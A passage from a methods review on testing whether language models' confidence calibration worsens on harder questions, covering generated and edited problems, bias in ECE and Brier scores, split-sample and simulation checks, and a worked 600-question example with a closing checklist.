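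GRACE's basic measure multiplies confidence by +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then averages the results. A second version, *CalScore*, gives more weight to clues at which few people have answered correctly. These scores are useful for finding confident errors that people are unlikely to catch, but they mix calibration with accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence averages zero. A model that is always right but states 60% confidence gets a better score, 0.6, although its calibration gap is −0.40 and the first model's is zero. To test for degradation, researchers would need the calibration gap after each share of the clues.

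### Generated problems

A computer program can produce thousands of problems at any chosen difficulty, along with their answers. The exact problems are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and the answers are correct unless the program has a bug.

Programs can also vary two sources of difficulty separately. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) measures how fast accuracy on arithmetic problems changes with the number of digits while the number of operations stays fixed, and vice versa. A calibration study could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in the same way. It might find, for example, that a model's confidence falls with its accuracy as numbers get longer, but not as operations are added. The measured slopes can be misleading where accuracy is already close to 0% or 100%, because it has little room to change.

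Adding steps can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model misjudges every step by the same amount. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) joined four unrelated questions into a chain that counted as correct only if all four answers were correct. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, stated 90% to 98% confidence in single answers. Multiplying the four confidences gave an expected success rate of 65% to 91% for the chains, depending on the test condition, but only 29% to 42% succeeded. The calibration error was 2.3 to 2.9 times as large for chains as for single answers.

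Here is how this works for a model that states 95% confidence in every step and gets 77% of them right, if errors are independent:

| Steps | Confidence (0.95ⁿ) | Accuracy (0.77ⁿ) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.59 | +0.31 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.35 | +0.46 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.07 | +0.53 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.00 | +0.21 |

As chains get longer, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows at first and then shrinks, because accuracy can't go below zero while confidence continues to fall. Comparing one step with four would therefore show calibration getting much worse, while comparing ten with thirty would show it improving. To find out whether the model has special trouble with long chains, researchers should also measure its confidence on single steps and compare the gap on whole chains with the gap expected from the single-step results.

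Several studies show that confidence can respond to generated difficulty. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tested a *diffusion* language model, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Its average confidence in the answer fell from about 0.99 on simple additions to 0.55 on nested operations. Whether this drop is large enough for good calibration depends on accuracy. If the model got half of the nested problems right, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be only +0.05, but if it got a fifth right, the gap would be +0.35. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several solutions and found that confidence fell as complexity rose when models reasoned at length. When they reasoned only briefly, confidence stayed high while the share of solutions they found dropped sharply. This resembles the difference between reasoning and chat models on LifeEval.

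Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, generated problems in which a model learns general rules and then has to revise its conclusions as exceptions appear. All the names are made-up words, so the model can't rely on facts it already knows. GPT-5.1's accuracy on one type of problem fell from 93.0% in the easy version to 70.5% in the hard one.

However, the hard problems differ from the easy ones in several ways at once. They have more objects, more distractions and longer chains. In the problems where GPT-5.1's accuracy fell, a hard conversation also had about 17 scored questions instead of 4, so the model had much more text to keep track of. Varying one setting at a time would show which of these differences matter.

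A harder setting doesn't always make a problem harder for a particular model. In another of the DERELAB tasks, one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, got 53.7% of the easy questions right and 60.6% of the hard ones. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of generated puzzles in English and Korean, deals with this by adjusting the settings until a reference model's accuracy falls within a chosen range for each level, with neighboring levels at least 10 percentage points apart. These levels measure difficulty for the reference model, so a calibration study should check their order on a few other models besides the one it tests.

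Raising difficulty can also change the length of responses. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of generated mathematics problems, accuracy fell from near 100% to zero as complexity increased. Responses first grew longer, but on some tasks they became shorter at the highest levels. If a study computes confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a response, these changes in length will affect the gap between confidence and accuracy.

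In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models simple images and asked, for example, which of two circles was larger. They controlled difficulty through the size of the difference and made many images at each level, randomizing irrelevant details such as exact positions. Confidence predicted errors even among questions of equal difficulty. As the difference grew and the questions became easier, confidence rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones. This pattern did not fully appear on complex visual reasoning. The researchers also rescaled confidence to fit the results before checking calibration, so the study provides little evidence about the gap between the models' original confidence and their accuracy.

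Even within a level, these images were not equally hard. When the circles were the same size, one model chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time, so it could judge a small difference correctly more easily when the upper circle was larger. Researchers can balance the images at every level so that the upper circle is larger in half of them, but only if they know about the bias.

### Editing one feature of a question

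Researchers can start from realistic questions and edit them to vary their difficulty. The original and edited versions of each question share the same subject and most of the same wording. Researchers must still show that the edit changes difficulty.

Cui tested this with features that seemed to make questions hard. A language model edited school word problems from GSM8K and logic problems from BBH, changing one feature each time, and 16 or 17 small models answered both versions:

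| Edit | Change in accuracy, GSM8K | Change in accuracy, BBH | Edits that worked as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to make questions harder | −15 points | −24 points | 71% and 78% |
| Meant to make questions easier | +32 points | +29 points | 92% and 85% |

The features clearly affect difficulty, but between a fifth and a third of the edits meant to make questions harder did not make them harder. Researchers should test their edits on other models before using them in a calibration study.

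The edits also change more than the chosen feature. In one example, a shopper buys four kinds of clothing instead of three. This adds an item to keep track of, but it also makes the question longer and changes the answer from $243 to $288, so it needs a new answer key. If the editor makes a mistake or leaves something unclear, accuracy will fall because of the flaw rather than the added difficulty. People should check the harder versions especially carefully, because lower accuracy is expected there and a flawed edit is easy to miss.

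Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each economics problem, which left the answer unchanged, so no new answer keys were needed. If a key was wrong, a model would usually be marked wrong on both versions, so key errors could make the effect look smaller but could hardly create one. Of the 38 models, 37 became less accurate. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. This difference is partly because models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated originals, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated ones, and accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model never solves. Akimitsu asked models to rate difficulty but not to state their confidence in their answers, so the effect on the calibration gap is unknown.

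A follow-up could ask for confidence and add a third version with a harmless passage of the same length. With 100 problems, it might produce these invented results:

| Version | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Harmless passage added | 0.84 | 0.77 | +0.07 |
| Misleading passage added | 0.82 | 0.60 | +0.22 |

The misleading passage raises the gap by 0.17 compared with the original. A harmless passage raises it by 0.02, so the estimated effect of the misleading content is 0.15.

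Using the same problems in every version also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 22 of the 100 problems go from right to wrong when the misleading passage replaces the harmless one, and 5 go from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then about 0.049. If the two versions used unrelated problems, the standard error would be 0.065, and the study would need about 70% more problems to be equally precise.

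## Analysing a fixed set of questions, with a worked example

Researchers often have only an existing benchmark and a model's answers to it, and can't write new questions that vary difficulty in a controlled way. They can still check whether an apparent loss of calibration comes from sorting, noise, wrong answer keys or an uneven mix of subjects.

A constructed example shows how much those checks can matter. A model answers 600 questions and states its confidence in each answer. A separate group of people has tried the same questions, and researchers use the people's solve rates to divide the questions into an easy half and a hard half:

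| Group | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard | 300 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

The calibration gap rises by 0.20 from easy to hard. Less than half of that rise will remain at the end of the analysis.

### Fixing the claim and the rules in advance

The choice of difficulty measure depends on the claim being tested. In this example, the claim is that the model becomes more overconfident on questions that people find harder, so human solve rates are the right measure. The researchers should write this down before scoring the model's answers, along with the cut-off between the groups, the metric, how they will label familiar questions and when they will leave a question out. Otherwise they can keep trying alternatives until one shows a trend. If someone tests five unrelated difficulty measures on a perfectly calibrated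 model, there is a 23% chance at least one shows a "significant" trend at the usual 5% level. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and listed where they later departed from it.

The rules should cover refusals too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal or unreadable reply as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better calibrated. But this rule can have the same effect, since a random answer to a four-option question at 25% confidence has an average gap of zero. If a model refuses a quarter of the hard questions and has a gap of +0.20 on the rest, the gap for the whole group falls to +0.15. Researchers should report the number of refusals in each group, and the gap with and without them.

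### Choosing a metric

The signed calibration gap should be the main result. It shows the direction of the error, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy average out to zero. ECE has neither advantage. It uses the absolute difference in each bin, so chance differences in both directions increase it. If a model is perfectly calibrated and gives n answers in a bin at confidence p, the average absolute difference in that bin is about

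0.80 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model should expect:

| Answers per bin | Accuracy 0.95 | Accuracy 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 30 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard questions right has an ECE more than twice as high on the hard questions. Adding more bins of 30 answers doesn't remove this bias, because ECE is an average over bins. The bias raises ECE whenever accuracy falls towards 50%, so a rise in ECE is not enough evidence by itself that calibration has degraded.

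Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. Ordinary ECE was most inflated for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias, reports milder inflation in a real language model, whose average ECE fell from 0.263 on random subsets of 50 questions to 0.240 on subsets of 500. The inflation was small because the model was badly miscalibrated, so noise rarely changed the direction of the error in a bin.

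Several estimators remove most of this bias. One works with squared differences and subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin:

(confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

For a bin of 30 answers with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.50, this gives 0.0100 − 0.0086 = 0.0014. Chance alone would produce most of the apparent 10-point error. Some bins will have negative results, which should stay in the average because replacing them with zero would restore part of the bias. The absolute differences in ordinary ECE have no such simple correction. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) therefore approximates the noise in each bin with a normal distribution, estimates how much the noise inflates ECE, and subtracts that amount.

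Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a method that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin. It was more accurate than noise subtraction for miscalibrated models but less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. A study of degradation may compare a calibrated group with a miscalibrated one, so reporting estimates from both methods would be sensible.

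Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the answers by confidence, score each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and subtract the confidence to get its error. They then multiply each error by the next one and average the products. If the model is calibrated, neighboring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If it is overconfident, the errors are negative on average, which makes the average product positive. For 300 answers at 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, the average product should be about (−0.20)² = 0.04. For a calibrated model, it would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The basic version assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, but language models often repeat round numbers, so most studies would need the paper's extended version, which handles ties.

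None of these corrected measures shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. They are useful alongside the signed gap because they can detect miscalibration even when overconfidence at one confidence level cancels underconfidence at another in the signed gap.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, has a different advantage. It is a *proper score*, which means a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its average accuracy on the data set as its confidence in every answer. That strategy doesn't minimize the Brier score if some answers are more likely to be right than others.

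But a higher Brier score on hard questions is not evidence of worse calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard way to split the score when all answers in a bin have the same confidence:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

- The calibration term is the average of (confidence − accuracy)² over the bins, weighted by bin size. Many papers call it "reliability", but it has nothing to do with the reliability of a difficulty measure.
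- Resolution is the weighted average of (bin accuracy − overall accuracy)², which is large when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.
- Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which depends only on how many answers are right.

Suppose the model in the example states exactly 0.90 on every easy question and 0.80 on every hard one:

| Group | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty |
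|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 |

The score rises by 0.19, but only 0.04 of this comes from calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 0.60 on every hard question would still score 0.24.

The same formula explains why metrics can disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence measures on 842 questions. Agreement among a model's repeated answers had a higher ECE than its stated confidence, but twice the resolution and the lowest Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), one model had its worst ECE in Chinese (0.42), but its Brier score there was among the best outside English. The model got so few Chinese questions right that the uncertainty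 term was close to zero. The paper advises against interpreting calibration metrics when accuracy is at or below chance, as it easily can be in the hardest group of a benchmark.

### Keeping the scored answers out of the difficulty measure

The example measures difficulty by people's answers, which have no connection with the model's. Researchers without such data may have to use the tested model's own results. Suppose the 600 questions cover 20 subjects, with 30 questions each, and the researchers want to compare the ten subjects that are hardest for the model with the other ten. If they used the same answers both to rank the subjects and to score the model, bad luck alone could create a trend.

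Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, were concerned with statistical effects of this kind in experiments on people. Their solution is the *split-sample method*:

1. Divide each subject's questions at random into two halves, here of 15 questions each.
2. Rank the subjects by the model's accuracy on one half.
3. Measure the calibration gap on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the analysis and average the two results.

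Bad luck in one half doesn't affect the other, so it can no longer create a trend. Juslin and colleagues report that Klayman and colleagues no longer found a significant hard-easy effect when they applied the method to eight general-knowledge topics.

The result depends partly on which questions happen to fall in which half. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) reviews split-half methods for cognitive tests and recommends many random splits instead of a single split, such as odd against even questions. Calibration researchers can do the same and average the results. The average no longer depends on one particular split, but even a thousand splits add no new answers, so the uncertainty from having only 600 questions remains. Splitting also makes a real trend look smaller, because a ranking based on 15 questions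 per subject is less reliable than one based on 30.

To measure the difficulty of single questions, researchers can split attempts instead. For example, they can run the model ten times on each question, use five runs to estimate difficulty and score the other five. This removes the effect of luck in individual answers, but not the effect of errors the model repeats. If the model runs without randomness, all ten attempts will be the same, and the questions labelled hard will be exactly the ones the model got wrong.

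Results from other models avoid this problem if their errors are not too similar. Sun and colleagues have published difficulty estimates for every question in their 25 benchmarks, but anyone testing a model that was used to produce those estimates should refit them without that model. For generated questions, researchers can check the difficulty levels on a fresh batch. *NOLLI* generated 50 new puzzles per level for a sample of its tasks, and the levels still differed enough in difficulty for the reference model.

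### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

Researchers can use a simulation to estimate how much degradation the sorting itself produces. They keep the questions and the model's stated confidence but replace the real marks with random ones, so that an answer given at 80% confidence is marked right with probability 0.8. They then sort the questions as in the real study, compute the degradation, and repeat the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. The simulated model is perfectly calibrated by design, so any degradation must come from sorting or chance.

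In the example, the groups depend only on people's answers, so the random marks can't change them. The simulated degradation averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 300 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 0.029

About 95% of simulated results therefore fall between −0.06 and +0.06, and sorting and chance can't plausibly explain the observed 0.20.

The result is very different if the researchers rank the 20 subjects by the scored answers. Suppose the model states 85% confidence on every question and has exactly an 85% chance of answering each correctly. Its accuracy on the 30 questions in a subject varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.065. The ten subjects with the lowest accuracy average about 0.10 below the other ten, so the measured degradation is about 0.10 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With the split-sample method, the simulated degradation averages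 zero.

Any simulation has to reproduce every way in which the model's errors could affect the groups:

| Source of difficulty | What each simulated run must include |
|---|---|
| Independent people | New marks only, since the groups stay fixed |
| The scored answers | Sorting again with the simulated marks |
| A pool that includes the tested model | New difficulty estimates, with simulated marks in place of that model's real ones |
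| Separate attempts by the tested model | Two sets of simulated marks that repeat errors as often as the real model does |
| A filter based on older models | All the submitted questions, simulated errors that overlap with the older models' errors, and the filter itself |

The last two rows require an estimate of how often errors recur, from repeated runs or from unfiltered questions. A simulation that draws every mark independently would show a gap of zero in the earlier example where filtering on one older model's failures gave a calibrated model a gap of +0.25, so the filter would appear harmless.

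Researchers can turn the simulation into a significance test by counting how often the simulated result exceeds the real one. In one example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), about 1.6% of 1,000 simulated data sets had a calibration error above the observed 0.179, so the classifier was probably miscalibrated. But *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) reports that a version of this test rejected calibration too often in earlier experiments, so a result just under the usual 5% threshold is weak evidence of miscalibration.

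### Checking the answer keys

Next, experts check the answer keys and the wording without seeing the model's answers or the questions' difficulty groups, because they might search harder for flaws in questions labeled hard. The check should cover answers marked right as well as those marked wrong.

Suppose the experts find 30 wrong keys in the hard group and none in the easy group. The model's answers to all 30 questions were marked wrong, and its average confidence on them was 0.80, the same as on the rest of the group. Removing these questions leaves 180 right answers out of 270, an accuracy of 0.667. The hard group's gap falls from 0.20 to 0.133, so a third of the apparent degradation came from the wrong keys.

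If the experts can agree on the right answers, correcting the keys is better than removing the questions, because it keeps the same questions in the group. If the model were right on 24 of the 30 under the corrected keys, its accuracy would be 204/300 = 0.68 and its gap 0.12. The rest of the example assumes that the researchers removed the 30 questions.

### Comparing the groups at equal familiarity

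The researchers now divide each group into familiar and unfamiliar questions, using a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answers, such as how often the subject and the answer appear together in a large collection of text:

| Group | Familiarity | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Familiar | 200 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Easy | Unfamiliar | 100 | 0.86 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
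| Hard | Familiar | 90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Hard | Unfamiliar | 180 | 0.78 | 0.60 | +0.18 |

Two thirds of the easy questions are familiar, compared with one third of the hard ones. In both groups, the model is more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so the larger share of them among the hard questions adds to the apparent degradation in calibration.

*Standardization* removes it by giving both groups the same mix. Demographers do something similar when they compare death rates in a young town and an old one as if both had the same age distribution. With equal weight on familiar and unfamiliar questions, the gaps are

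easy: 0.5 × (−0.04) + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.02

hard: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.11

The degradation is now 0.09. The choice of equal weights makes little difference here, because the gap rises by 0.08 on familiar questions and by 0.10 on unfamiliar ones, and any other weighting would give a result between those two figures. If the rises were 0 and 0.18, equal weights would also give 0.09, but researchers should then report the two results separately, because the average would hide that all the degradation was on unfamiliar questions.

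### How certain the remaining degradation is

The standard error of a calibration gap is the standard deviation of (confidence − outcome) across the questions, divided by the square root of their number. In this example, the model gives the same confidence to every question in a row of the table, so only the outcomes vary. The squared standard error for each row is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n. Each row has a weight of 0.5 in its group's gap, so the standard error of the standardized degradation is

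√(0.25 × (0.00019 + 0.00172 + 0.00178 + 0.00133)) = 0.035

| Stage of the analysis | Degradation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original results | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| After removing wrong keys | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| At equal familiarity | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The original confidence interval doesn't include the final estimate of 0.09. The interval accounts for chance, but not for wrong answer keys or an uneven mix of questions. Using ten times as many questions of the same quality would have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

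The researchers can conclude that, among equally familiar questions, the model is probably more overconfident on those that people find harder. The best estimate of the increase is 9 points, but it could be anywhere from very small to about 16 points. They cannot conclude that human difficulty causes the overconfidence, because the hard questions may also be longer or have a different answer format. Errors in the familiarity labels would leave some of the false degradation in the estimate, while noise in the human solve rates would make the real degradation look too small. If the researchers only want to know how much more to distrust the model on a similar mix of hard questions, the unadjusted figure of 0.133 is more relevant.

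The study is also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. It would need about four times as many questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true degradation of 0.05.

Repeated runs on the same questions are no substitute for more questions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 47 trick questions in three runs. With a medium amount of reasoning, one model's ECE averaged 0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs. Without reasoning it was 0.044, and the paper rightly says that the two can't be told apart. The standard deviation shows only how much results vary between runs on these 47 questions, not how much they might vary on another 47. Researchers with several runs should average them for each question and then compute the standard error across questions. Errors can be correlated among questions that share a passage or a subject, so it is safer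 to resample those questions as a block.

The usual bootstrap is poorly suited to computing confidence intervals for ECE. It resamples the observed answers and recomputes ECE each time, but resampling adds noise, so the resampled ECEs tend to be even more inflated than the original. A better choice is an interval designed for a noise-corrected version of ECE, such as the one in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024).

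### Repeating the analysis with another difficulty measure

The last step is to sort the same 570 questions by a different measure, such as the error rates of other models from several families, and repeat the comparison at equal familiarity. If the degradation is then 0.15, the conclusion that calibration worsens on harder questions doesn't depend on using human difficulty. If it is 0.01, the researchers should limit their claim to questions that are hard for people.

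Both measures are applied to the same answers, so similar results from them are not independent confirmation. If the model happened to do badly on questions that are hard by both measures, both results will be too high. To find out whether the two results really differ, researchers can resample the questions, compute both degradations each time, and look at the spread of the difference between them. They should report both results regardless of the outcome, and keep the measure they chose in advance as the main one.

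### A checklist for published claims

A reader can judge most claims that calibration worsens with difficulty by asking:

- Who finds the "hard" questions hard, and does the claim concern the same people or models?
- Could the tested model's scored answers, or a filter based on similar models, have influenced which questions count as hard? If so, how much degradation would a calibrated model show after the same sorting?
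- Does the paper give confidence and accuracy for each group? If it gives only ECE, how many answers are in each bin, and what ECE would noise alone produce?
- How many different questions does each group contain, and does the paper give an interval for the *difference* between the groups?
- Did anyone check the keys and wording in both groups without seeing the model's answers?
- Do the easy and hard questions differ in familiarity, subject, length or answer format?
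- How many answers did the model refuse to give in each group, and how did the researchers score them?
- Did the researchers choose the difficulty measure and cut-offs in advance, and does another reasonable measure give a similar result?
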